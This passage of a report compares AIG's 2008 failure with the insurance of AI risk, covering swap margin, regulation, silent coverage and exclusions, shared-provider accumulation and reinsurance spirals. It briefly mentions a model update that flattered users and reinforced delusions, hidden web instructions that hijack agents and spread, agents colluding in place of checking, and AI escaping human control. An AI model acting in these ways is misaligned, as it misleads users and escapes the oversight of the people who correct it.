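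Peirce, who later became a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), concludes that AIG "did not need another regulator" but better risk management. She thinks letting AIG fail would have taught other companies this lesson, and that relying on supervisors to spot problems in time is dangerous. The record supports her view of supervisors, but it is less clear that customers would have done better at spotting problems. Harrington thinks the buyers of AIG's swaps either didn't realize the swaps were underpriced or didn't care, perhaps because they expected the government to step in. Buyers who held collateral also had less reason to worry about how AIG managed its risks.

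Her argument is strongest against reforms that depend on an official noticing a danger. A rule that makes every seller put up money when it takes on a risk doesn't require anyone to foresee a crash.

### Putting money behind swaps

Viral Acharya and the economist Alberto Bisin studied why buyers of protection fail to stop a seller from promising too much. Suppose a seller has $30 and promises a bank up to $30 if house prices crash. The bank pays for full protection, but the seller then makes the same promise to two other banks. In a crash it owes $90, so each bank gets $10. The first bank has lost two-thirds of its protection without being told, and the seller has collected three fees on the same $30. If the first bank could see the seller's other contracts, it could demand a lower fee for the extra risk or refuse to deal. In a private market it can't see them, so sellers promise too much.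 Acharya and Richardson apply this argument to AIG, whose derivatives linked it to more than 1,500 companies, governments and investors.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law of 2010, addressed this problem partly by requiring common types of swap to go through a clearinghouse. This is a company that stands between buyer and seller, tracks what each member owes on the contracts it clears, and collects collateral from both sides. The act also requires firms to report their swaps to databases that regulators can search, although a buyer still can't look up everything a seller has promised.

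AIG's CDO swaps were too unusual for a clearinghouse, so they would have come under today's rules for uncleared swaps, which were phased in between 2016 and 2022. These rules require large traders to exchange collateral as prices move and to post initial margin, a deposit against future losses. The standard schedule sets this deposit at 5 percent of the covered amount for credit swaps of two to five years and 10 percent for longer ones. For AIG's $78 billion of CDO swaps, that would have been $3.9 billion to $7.8 billion. AIG was earning about $94 million a year on them, so the deposit alone would have equaled 41 to 83 years of fees.

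AIG would probably not have entered the business on those terms. Once prices fell, though, the rules would have been harsher than AIG's actual contracts, because they don't allow the generous thresholds that some of its buyers accepted. Margin makes a dangerous position harder to build, but anyone who builds one anyway runs short of cash sooner.

These rules would rarely apply to an AI insurer, which might be a specialist agency, a Lloyd's syndicate or a captive. A specialist agency designs and sells policies, while other insurers pay the claims. A syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, pools investors' money to back the policies it writes. A captive insures the firm that owns it, so a large AI developer could set up its own.

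In 2012 US regulators decided that a contract is insurance, not a swap, if a supervised insurer sells it and the buyer must have something to lose, prove an actual loss, and collect no more than that loss. A normal AI liability policy from any of the three would pass this test. A contract that paid a fixed sum without proof of loss whenever a particular model went offline might not.

The boundary also matters for banks, which still buy credit protection from insurers. Duarte (2026) reported in October, in *EU Officials Propose Guardrails for Insurers Participating in Unfunded SRTs*, that the European Union is considering tighter rules for insurers that sell banks unfunded protection. In these deals, the insurer promises to cover loan losses without putting up money in advance. Like AIG's swaps with European banks, they can reduce the capital a bank needs, but they protect the bank only if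 the insurer can pay.

### Choosing firms for special supervision

Dodd-Frank also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators led by the Treasury secretary. It can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress could threaten the financial system. The council designated AIG in July 2013, and later Prudential and MetLife. It chose AIG because other firms were exposed to the company, a forced sale of AIG's assets could push down prices, and AIG provided services that would be hard to replace.

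MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation. The judge found that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, had not properly estimated the resulting losses to others, and had ignored the cost of regulation to MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018. The council released AIG in September 2017, after the company sold businesses and cut back its derivatives, and released Prudential a year later. It has not designated another insurer since.

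Harrington had warned that designation would mark a company as too big to fail and let it borrow more cheaply than its rivals. After the ruling, he wrote in *Systemic Risk and Regulation* (Harrington 2016) that the case for designating insurers was misguided. MetLife's lawsuit is evidence against his warning about an unfair advantage, since a company that valued the designation would be unlikely to have sued to remove it.

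The power still exists, but the council now wants to use it less. In March 2026 its members voted unanimously, according to the US Treasury, to propose new guidance, the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The public could comment until 14 May. Under the proposal, the council would first try to deal with risky activities across an industry, and would designate a single company only if that failed. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects the MetLife ruling to two of the proposed requirements, that the council weigh costs against benefits and that it assess how likely a company is to get into distress. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the path to designation would become longer and narrower.

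The likelihood test would have worked badly on AIG. In 2006 AIG had a high credit rating, and its model put the chance of any loss on a typical CDO swap at 0.15 percent. An official relying on either would have judged distress very unlikely. A company that insures rare AI disasters would also look healthy in nearly every year before one occurred.

Designation suits AI insurers poorly. A specialist agency bears few claims itself, and a captive or a Lloyd's syndicate would probably be far too small to designate. The council could recommend that state regulators look at AI cover as an activity, but it can't force them to act.

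### Capital for each insurer, or for the whole group?

State regulators closed some of the gaps that AIG had exposed. Since 2010, insurers have had to show on their own balance sheets the investments they buy with cash from securities lending, and list each one, even if an affiliate runs the lending program. A Texas regulator could now see if an insurer had put cash it had promised to repay within a month into 30-year mortgage securities.

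State regulators also wanted to see the finances of the whole group. In 2020 their national association adopted a liquidity stress test for large life insurers and a group capital calculation, which adds up the capital and capital requirements of every company in a group, including those that don't sell insurance. Since January 2026 the association has expected every state to have both in law to keep its accreditation. The group calculation is a warning tool, and a poor result doesn't oblige a group to raise capital. The Federal Reserve completed a binding group capital requirement in 2023, but only for insurers that own a bank.

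Regulators still disagree about which capital matters most. Brookings' *Source of weakness* defends the traditional US method, in which each insurer holds enough capital for the policies it sold. It criticizes the European preference for group capital because a group total ignores the legal separation between companies. AIG's case shows why regulators need both figures. A combined total for its life insurers hid the shortfalls at individual companies, while regulators who looked at the insurers one at a time could not see the swap unit that needed the same cash.

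State capital rules apply to whoever bears the risk, so they can miss a concentration of risk created by a specialist agency. Suppose an agency sells $1 billion of cover against failures of the same AI model and places a tenth of it with each of ten insurers. Each insurer's regulator sees $100 million, which may look modest. Only the agency knows that all ten could face claims on the same day, and it has no capital requirement to match. AIG held its whole position in one firm, but in both cases no capital supervisor sees the total exposure.

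A captive usually faces lighter capital rules than an ordinary insurer because its only customer is its owner. That reason is weaker if outsiders depend on the captive for compensation. Similar concerns have come up in life insurance, where companies have moved long-term obligations to captives and offshore reinsurers. *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (Berry, 2026) reports worries that these transfers weaken state oversight and that some insurers may not have set aside enough to pay claims.

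A Lloyd's syndicate faces the strictest rules of the three. Lloyd's, supervised by the Bank of England, sets how much capital must back each syndicate, and it has a central fund that can pay policyholders if a member's money runs out. Lloyd's can also add up exposures across its syndicates, but it can't include the AI cover that other insurers have sold.

### The international rules

International regulators, like the US council, began by naming dangerous firms. In July 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the major economies, listed nine insurers that it considered systemically important worldwide, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential. The board stopped updating the list a few years later and abandoned it in 2022.

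It relies instead on a framework that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) adopted in 2019, under which regulators monitor risky activities and trends across the industry. This is close to what the Geneva Association had asked for. The IAIS's *Insurance and financial stability* had already given AIG's kind of business, selling credit default swaps for purposes other than hedging, as an example of non-traditional activity that can add to systemic risk.

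In December 2024, the IAIS also agreed on a global capital standard for large international insurance groups. It has no legal force until countries adopt it. The United States plans to use its own method of adding up capital company by company, which the IAIS accepted as a basis for comparable results. The IAIS scheduled its members to assess their own progress in 2026, with closer outside checks starting in 2027.

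Some regulators now also require large insurers to plan for their own failure. On 23 November 2026 the Financial Stability Board published a list of 24 insurers with such plans, including seven newly added Japanese companies, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Japanese Insurers Added to FSB Roster, Bringing Total to 24* (2026). Nine jurisdictions reported insurers for the list. Such a plan would have helped in September 2008, when officials had about a day to work out which parts of AIG could safely fail.

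A new AI insurer would fall outside most of these reforms. The capital standard is meant for groups that operate in at least three countries and have at least $50 billion in assets or $10 billion in annual premiums. A large insurer that backed an agency's policies could meet that threshold, but AI cover might be a tiny part of its business. The monitoring framework is more promising because it covers activities across the industry and has no minimum size. However, it works only if insurers report how much AI risk they have taken on.

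## Who bears losses from AI failures today, and could they all come at once?

Most insurers don't know how much AI risk they carry, because most of it sits in policies that never mention AI. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was silent coverage, meaning that the policy neither named the risk nor excluded it. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks such as placing orders or changing software with little or no human supervision.)

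Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and runs a certification standard for AI agents. The company benefits if readers conclude that existing policies are inadequate and that better ones are possible. More than 30 co-authors, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon, and the insurers QBE and Generali, contributed to the study or reviewed parts of it, but they don't necessarily agree with all of it.

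### Policies that never mention AI

Suppose a law firm has professional liability cover with wording from 2020. An AI tool invents a court case, the firm relies on it, and a client loses $3 million. The policy covers the firm's errors and has no terms about AI, so the insurer may well owe the money, even though it based its price on human lawyers' mistakes.

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND spent much of 2026 reading the policy forms that insurers file with US regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes their findings. Some insurers exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and the largest group does neither. RAND concluded that silence leaves a customer with a possible claim and a higher chance of a dispute over it. Romanosky and Robinson identified the silent group by elimination, so its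 size is less certain than the existence of the other two. (Romanosky is also a co-author of the study by Trout and colleagues, so the two reports are not fully independent.)

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people who help to buy insurance for companies in six countries. More than 60 percent of those at firms with over 50 employees believed that their current insurance covered risks from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Many of them may be right for now, but only because their policies don't mention these risks.

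Insurers may also be too relaxed about AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is weak evidence at most.

AIG's investors couldn't see what its swaps covered, but AIG itself had a list of the contracts. An insurer with silent coverage doesn't even have a list of which policies expose it to AI losses. Its liability policy for a dental practice might carry a lot of AI risk or none, depending on what software the practice bought last month.

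### Exclusions and specialist policies

Insurers are starting to exclude AI-related losses from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. More than 80 percent of US property and casualty policies use the organization's forms, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions.

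The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for some of its specialty policies. It rules out claims over the use and development of AI, staff training on AI, and a company's public statements about AI. Executives would have no cover if investors sued them for exaggerating the company's AI abilities or for disclosing too little.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. AIG had also sought approval for AI exclusions by November 2025, the Financial Times reported, but said it had no plans to use them yet. An insurer with an approved exclusion can choose whether to remove cover when a policy is renewed, so these filings are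 better evidence of where the market is heading than of who has lost cover so far.

A few insurers, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures. Munich Re covers losses when a model performs worse than promised, and the startup Armilla covers legal costs and damages from errors such as invented facts. CSIS reports that these policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much.

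RAND found no standalone AI policies in the filings of admitted insurers, which are the insurers that states license. If an admitted insurer fails, its customers can generally turn to a state fund. A company that buys specialist AI cover may therefore lack this protection, although Lloyd's central fund backs some of these policies.

The table shows who bears the same loss under each of the main arrangements. A retailer's AI agent sells goods at the wrong prices and promises refunds it shouldn't, at a total cost of $40 million. The retailer's contract limits the AI developer's liability to $1 million. The table omits deductibles.

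| Retailer's insurance | Developer pays | Insurers pay | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent policy with a $100 million limit, and the insurer accepts the claim | $1 million | $39 million | Nothing |
| The same policy, but the two sides settle a dispute for half the claim | $1 million | $19.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Policy with an AI exclusion | $1 million | Nothing | $39 million |
| Policy with an AI exclusion, plus a $25 million specialist policy | $1 million | $25 million | $14 million |

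An exclusion protects the insurer, but someone still has to bear the loss. If the retailer can't afford $39 million, its customers and suppliers will bear part of it.

The specialist policy might also pay less than the table suggests. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control accumulation risk with low limits and with exclusions for failures that originate with the supplier of the underlying model. These exclusions remove coverage for the losses most likely to hit many customers together. They are hard to apply, though, because without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell whether an error came from the model or from the software the customer built around it.

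### What OpenAI and Anthropic can cover

The companies that build the models don't have much insurance either. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case over its use of pirated books. CSIS says Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet, while EconoFact reports that it is unclear how much the company will pay directly. In October, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that insurance did not pay the full amount, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering.

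The prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. This warning is consistent with what insurers are offering, but it isn't a forecast. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later complain of being misled.

Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses without limit. These have the opposite effect to the retailer's contract above, because they concentrate losses in one firm, which may not be able to pay, instead of spreading them among thousands. If 2,000 customers each had a valid claim for $1 million, a developer that had capped its liability at $100,000 per customer would owe $200 million, and the customers and their insurers would bear the other $1.8 billion. With uncapped indemnities, the developer would owe the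 whole $2 billion, nearly seven times the cover that OpenAI reportedly has.

EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. A developer could put that money into a captive, an insurer it owns, which would help claimants somewhat because the developer couldn't easily spend the money on something else. But a captive funded with $500 million from its owner doesn't increase what the owner can pay unless it also buys reinsurance from outsiders. The owner would also struggle to refill the captive after a disaster that had ruined its own business.

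The largest costs so far have come from how developers built their models. In one database that RAND examined, 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or improper training. Public reports of harm are mostly about misinformation or deepfakes, which accounted for 599 of 713 incidents in another database. An insurer can't learn much from either set of cases about how often a company's AI agent will make an expensive mistake.

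### How one event could produce thousands of claims

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of deployments of the large models that AI agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues. They take this estimate from another source, and elsewhere in the study they describe it as a share of what businesses spend to connect their own software to a provider's model. That measure is narrower because it would leave out firms that run freely available models on their own computers. By either measure, many seemingly unrelated companies share a supplier.

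A change at one provider can reach all of its customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. By contrast, nobody can change the judgment of every human accountant or lawyer overnight. Customers can also lose access to a model that works well, as when the US government used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

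An insurer with 1,000 AI policies, each with a $25 million limit and a $100,000 annual premium, would collect $100 million a year. If 30% of its customers used the same provider, and a fault in that provider's model cost each of them $3 million, the insurer would owe $900 million, or nine years of premiums. If the fault exhausted the limits of those 300 policies, the insurer would owe $7.5 billion.

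Trout and colleagues describe several other ways for losses to accumulate:

- Three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. An outage at one of them could stop agents that use quite different models.
- Many businesses use the same tools to build their agents. A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce could have leaked customer records from every company using it.
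- Different models can share a weakness. Researchers have shown that hidden instructions in a web page or message can take control of an agent and make it pass the same instructions to others.
- A single court ruling or new law can make thousands of companies liable for something they were all doing already. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped to cause the US liability insurance crisis of the 1980s.
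- Agents can lead one another astray. In one experiment, two agents each correctly recognized a scam, but then simply agreed with each other instead of checking, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw.

Interactions among AI agents are the most speculative source of loss. They haven't yet caused a catastrophe, and Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people worldwide study them full-time. Shared suppliers and legal rulings are much more familiar sources. A legal ruling could be especially awkward for an insurer because it can make customers that share no technology liable at the same time, for something they may have been doing for years.

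RAND identifies another source of losses: AI can make ordinary cyberattacks faster and more convincing. The victims don't need to use AI themselves, so an insurer could refuse to cover any company with an AI agent and still pay many claims after a wave of AI-assisted attacks.

### What makes a mass failure less likely

Most developers of AI applications keep a second provider ready in case the first one fails, according to Trout and colleagues. In the example above, if 200 of the 300 affected customers switched in time to avoid any loss, the insurer would owe $300 million instead of $900 million. Each provider also offers several families of models with different weaknesses, so a fault in one may not affect the others.

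A backup model works best when the failure is obvious. If a model stops responding, the customer's software can switch to another one within seconds. But agents often fail by giving wrong answers that look reasonable. The customer has no reason to switch until somebody notices, and by then the mistakes may have been accumulating for weeks.

Fast patching is another reason for optimism. Companies rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw is less likely to do damage for decades the way asbestos did. However, when a provider can patch thousands of customers' systems in a day, a faulty update can disrupt them all just as quickly.

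AI also seems to be getting more reliable for its typical user. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80 percent over two years, since (2 ÷ 4.5)² is about 0.2. The total number of incidents still quadrupled, and Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. It is also hard to tell from a falling average whether failures will coincide, since mortgage defaults were low on average until house prices fell everywhere.

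Nobody has a good estimate of the correlation between customers' losses, which would be the most useful number for an insurer. Trout and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks even simpler things, such as what share of AI agents depend on the same few providers or data sources. The correlation matters because even one too small to detect can make losses on a large book of policies far more volatile.

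### Is generative AI insurable?

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria from Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. The first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market, and the last two concern society and the law. Jia and colleagues assessed generative AI against all nine in a study published by the Geneva Association.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Assessment of generative AI |
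|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Hard to judge, because many systems lack systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that the insurer can afford | Fails, because faulty code or a failure in health care or finance could do enormous damage |
| Average loss | Moderate losses | Fails, because regulatory fines and large-scale misinformation can be very expensive |
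| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to set a price | Little data so far, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information | Customers who don't know much more about the risk than the insurer does | Fails, because insurers struggle to check how customers manage their AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
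| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society finds acceptable | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections |
| Legality | Clear legal rules | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Secondary accounts differ on which criteria generative AI fails. CSIS lists maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information, but the paper's own summary lists maximum possible loss, average loss and information. That summary describes loss frequency as a temporary problem that more claims will help to solve. CSIS also says in one place that generative AI is under strain on five other criteria and in another that it is at risk on six.

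A lack of data on past claims is much easier for an insurer to fix than a huge worst case. The insurer can collect data for a few years and set better prices. It can also limit its loss on any one customer, but 1,000 policies with $25 million limits still add up to $25 billion of possible claims, and more data on small losses won't reduce that total.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assessment is partly a matter of opinion. It treats generative AI as one risk, although a tool that summarizes documents and an agent that trades securities would score very differently. The assessment also has no separate criterion for correlation, which it mentions mainly as a reason total losses could be so large. In a later article in *Insights*, Eling, Jia and Wang also worry that insurance could enable reckless use of AI.

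The test would have helped AIG somewhat. Its CDO swaps might have met the criteria for average loss, since its model predicted almost none, and for information, since AIG had a list of the securities in each CDO. They would have failed on maximum possible loss, because they covered an amount equal to about four-fifths of AIG's capital. AIG could have seen this danger without estimating how likely a crash was. An AI insurer could likewise compare its total policy limits with its capital today, though silent coverage makes it hard to know which policies to include.

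### CrowdStrike and PHP

A software failure in 2024 gives some idea of how large a shared loss might be. On 19 July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Trout and colleagues put the US losses at tens of billions of dollars. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages, estimated shortly afterwards that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent of it, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

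Insurers could easily afford this. Trout and colleagues put worldwide cyber insurance premiums at about $16 billion a year, so the insured loss for these companies was 3 to 7 percent of one year's premiums. The insured loss was low mainly because the companies had so little cover. If insurers had covered 80 percent of the $5.4 billion, they would have paid $4.3 billion, more than a quarter of a year's premiums, for a mistake that CrowdStrike corrected within hours. Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer large companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. That would be good for customers, but a similar outage would then cost insurers far more.

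The second case caused much less damage. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but that there was no sign of mass exploitation.

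PHP is far more widespread than CrowdStrike's software, yet its flaws did less damage, so market share alone is a poor guide to how much damage a shared weakness will do. The difference seems to have been time. The PHP flaws did no harm until someone exploited them, so website owners had a chance to install the fixes, whereas CrowdStrike's update did its damage as soon as it arrived. A faulty update to an AI model would be more like CrowdStrike's, while a newly discovered way to hijack agents would be more like the PHP flaws.

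Insurers can learn little about the worst outcomes from either case, because one or two near misses are weak evidence about a disaster that comes once a century. The PHP episode does show that defenders can win a race against attackers, and insurers should count that as real evidence against the most alarming predictions.

### When the loss is a pandemic

Most AI losses so far have been ordinary business losses. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy. A solar company in Minnesota sued Google over false claims in AI search results that cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Losses like these may grow, but insurers have long covered misleading advice and defamation.

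Trout and colleagues distinguish these from two kinds of catastrophe. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for disasters that cost less than about $50 billion, such as a long outage at a major provider. They expect virtually none for larger disasters, such as an act of bioterrorism that AI helped someone carry out or an AI system that escapes human control. The table shows how far apart the amounts are.

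| Loss or source of cover | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported insurance | $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Upper end of what private insurers might cover, by Trout and colleagues' estimate | $50 billion |
| US losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 | $150 billion |
| US losses from the COVID-19 pandemic | $20 trillion |

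Trout and colleagues also describe a disaster that does $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the economy trillions, because insurers withdraw cover and companies stop adopting AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Even so, $100 billion is only half a percent of what COVID-19 cost the United States. All the world's insurers together couldn't cover losses as large as those from COVID-19, which raises the question of public backstops.

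An AI-assisted pandemic would not necessarily bankrupt the insurers that sell AI policies. Victims would have to show that a particular model had helped the attacker, which might take years, and a policy with a $50 million limit pays no more than that, however many people die. Most of the damage would not be covered by any AI policy.

Life insurers could be worse off, since their policies generally pay no matter what caused the death. A company with 5 million policies of $200,000 each would owe an extra $10 billion if a pandemic killed 1 percent of its customers. It would owe this even if none of its policies mentioned AI, and AI exclusions in liability policies would not reduce the amount.

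## Could an AI insurer spread losses as AIG did?

One bad failure of a widely used AI model could bankrupt an insurer. Whether the bankruptcy would hurt anyone besides the insurer's owners depends on how fast the insurer has to pay, whom it owes, what it shares with other insurers and where it has invested its money. No large AI insurer has failed yet, so much of the comparison with AIG is inferred from contracts, older insurance crises and simulations.

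### Could an AI insurer face cash calls?

AIG ran out of money because its swaps required it to hand over cash when prices fell, before any of the debt had defaulted. A normal liability policy pays only after someone suffers a loss and shows what caused it. Trout and colleagues expect showing the cause to be the hard part of AI claims. Adjusters will need records of what an agent did, and in large cases they may have to rerun prompts on the underlying model to find the source of an error.

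Slow payment gives a regulator time to act, although it doesn't make an insurer solvent. Suppose an insurer owes $2 billion after a model failure and has $1.5 billion. If the claims fall due over five years, a regulator can step in early and pay everyone 75 cents on the dollar. If they all fall due within ten days, the insurer has to sell investments quickly and may get much less than $1.5 billion for them.

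Parametric cover for AI risk could again leave an insurer needing cash quickly. It pays a fixed sum when a measurable event happens, without proof of loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers triggers such as an outage at an AI provider or the withdrawal of a model. It reports that the market has no accepted trigger yet, because an outage may not match what customers lose. If insurers agreed on one, customers would probably like the fast payment. But if 300 customers of the same provider each had $5 million of cover, a single outage could require their insurer to pay $1.5 billion within ten days.

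Performance guarantees might also pay out faster than liability policies. Under a product Munich Re introduced in 2018, an AI vendor promises customers that its model will perform to a certain standard, and Munich Re backs the promise. A measured shortfall is easier to prove than negligence, so such a guarantee could in principle produce many quick claims. Leung and colleagues point out that Munich Re caps each guarantee and gets regular reports, which should help it notice a cluster of failures early.

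The product closest to AIG's swaps covers the debt that pays for AI, not AI accidents. *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Barclays was in exploratory talks with insurers about default protection on more than $10 billion of loans for AI infrastructure. The protection would free regulatory capital, which Barclays could use for more lending. *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (Beinsure, 2026) reported that HSBC was looking into similar cover.

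AIG's European clients also bought swaps for capital relief, and AIG lost very little on them because the loans they covered were mostly sound and varied. Its swaps on CDOs ruined the company because they all depended on US housing. A policy on data-center loans would give a bank the same capital relief but concentrate the insurer's risk in one industry.

Credit insurers differ from AIG in two ways. Credit insurance normally pays only after a borrower defaults, so a fall in the market price of the loans wouldn't cost the insurer any cash. Insurers also seem to be limiting their exposure, whereas AIG's swap unit kept adding mortgage risk until that risk equaled most of the group's capital. Duarte and Shaw cite a survey by the broker Willis in which several credit insurers said they were near or at their limits for data centers.

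The first difference would disappear if insurers sold the protection as swaps with collateral terms. The cost of default swaps on technology companies reached a record in mid-October 2026 (Westbrook and Cooper, 2026, *AI Credit Worries Send Default Insurance to Record High*). A seller that had written such swaps at lower prices would have owed more collateral by then, even if every company it covered was still paying its debts.

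Even a reliable seller of protection may not make banks safer. Motivated by AIG's failure, Maeno, Morinaga and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of credit default swaps on financial contagion*, simulated 500 banks that lend to one another. The ten largest banks sold the others protection against every loan between banks. This hardly changed the number of failures in a severe crisis. The results got worse when the protected banks used their freed capital to lend more. Loans between banks made up 30 percent of assets, so a bank with $100 of assets and $9 of capital that lent the same amount again had $130 of assets, and its capital fell from 9 percent of assets to 6.9 percent. The system then withstood shocks about as well as if banks had held that lower ratio from the start.

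Protection did help in one case, when a few banks dominated the network. The simulated sellers were banks rather than insurers, and they had no collateral calls to meet. Still, the result is directly relevant to Barclays' plan, because the protection is meant to make room for more loans.

### Who loses if claims go unpaid?

When AIG ran short of cash, its largest swap customers already held collateral. Businesses with AI liability policies hold none, so if their insurer failed, a larger share of each business's claim would go unpaid.

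If 300 companies each had a valid $10 million claim and their insurer could pay only $1 billion of the $3 billion it owed, each company would get about $3.3 million and have to find the other $6.7 million. A bank could do that easily, but a software firm with $4 million of capital would go bankrupt. If the firm's claim was for harm to other people, those people would not be fully compensated.

The unpaid total in this example is $2 billion, spread over 300 companies. AIG was $11.4 billion behind on its collateral, and it owed $10 billion of that to six banks. Losses spread thinly among ordinary companies are painful, but they are much less likely to start a panic than losses at a few banks that owe money to many other firms.

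Losses could spread further if the policyholder were an AI developer. A developer that has promised to cover its customers' losses may need its insurer's money to do so. If the insurer fails, the developer may be unable to pay thousands of customers who never dealt with that insurer and could not check its finances. This is an inference from the indemnities developers have given, and it has not happened.

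### How London's reinsurers passed the same loss around

Insurers can also endanger one another through reinsurance, the insurance they buy for themselves. The worst example, at Lloyd's of London in the 1980s, involved no swaps or collateral calls.

Many Lloyd's syndicates sold excess-of-loss reinsurance, which pays the part of another insurer's loss above an agreed amount. They then bought the same kind of cover for themselves, often from syndicates that were doing the same. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a 1994 court judgment that called the result "a multiple game of pass the parcel."

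A small example shows how this could go wrong. Syndicates A, B and C each keep the first $10 million of any loss and buy $120 million of cover above that, A from B, B from C, and C from A. Each believes it can lose only $10 million on an event of up to $130 million. Then A's customers suffer a $100 million loss.

- A keeps $10 million and claims $90 million from B.
- B keeps $10 million and claims $80 million from C.
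- C keeps $10 million and claims $70 million from A.
- A has already kept its $10 million, so it tries to pass the whole $70 million to B. Only $30 million of its cover is left, and A is stuck with the other $40 million.
- The $30 million travels through B and C and comes back to A, which has no cover left and has to pay it.

A ends up losing $80 million, and B and C lose $10 million each. The total is still $100 million, but the syndicates have sent one another $330 million of claims. The syndicate that runs out of cover first bears most of the loss, and nobody can easily tell in advance which one that will be.

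In 1988 an explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The direct loss to the London market was about $1 billion, but reinsurers billed one another for it until claims totaled at least $10 billion. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) says that some reinsurers at Lloyd's had covered the same risk at several levels without realizing it. Claims reached them again when they were already short of cash, which also delayed payment to those they owed. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) calls the unwinding of this spiral of claims a key factor in the crisis at Lloyd's in the early 1990s.

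Reinsurance alone was enough to spread large losses between insurers and hide who would bear them. The market has since become more careful. Heinrich and colleagues cite a stress test by Park and Xie, which found that the default of one big reinsurer would do very limited damage to US insurers.

AI cover shows some overlap between insurers, but there is no evidence of a spiral. Leung and colleagues list Munich Re as guaranteeing model performance, selling AI liability cover to small businesses through a subsidiary, and helping to insure Google Cloud customers. They also list Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's, as backing two separate AI products. One model failure could therefore lead to claims on the same insurer under several contracts. The insurer can manage this if it adds up its exposure across those contracts, but the problem is much worse if it then buys reinsurance from firms that carry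 the same exposure.

### What happens when insurers share a blind spot?

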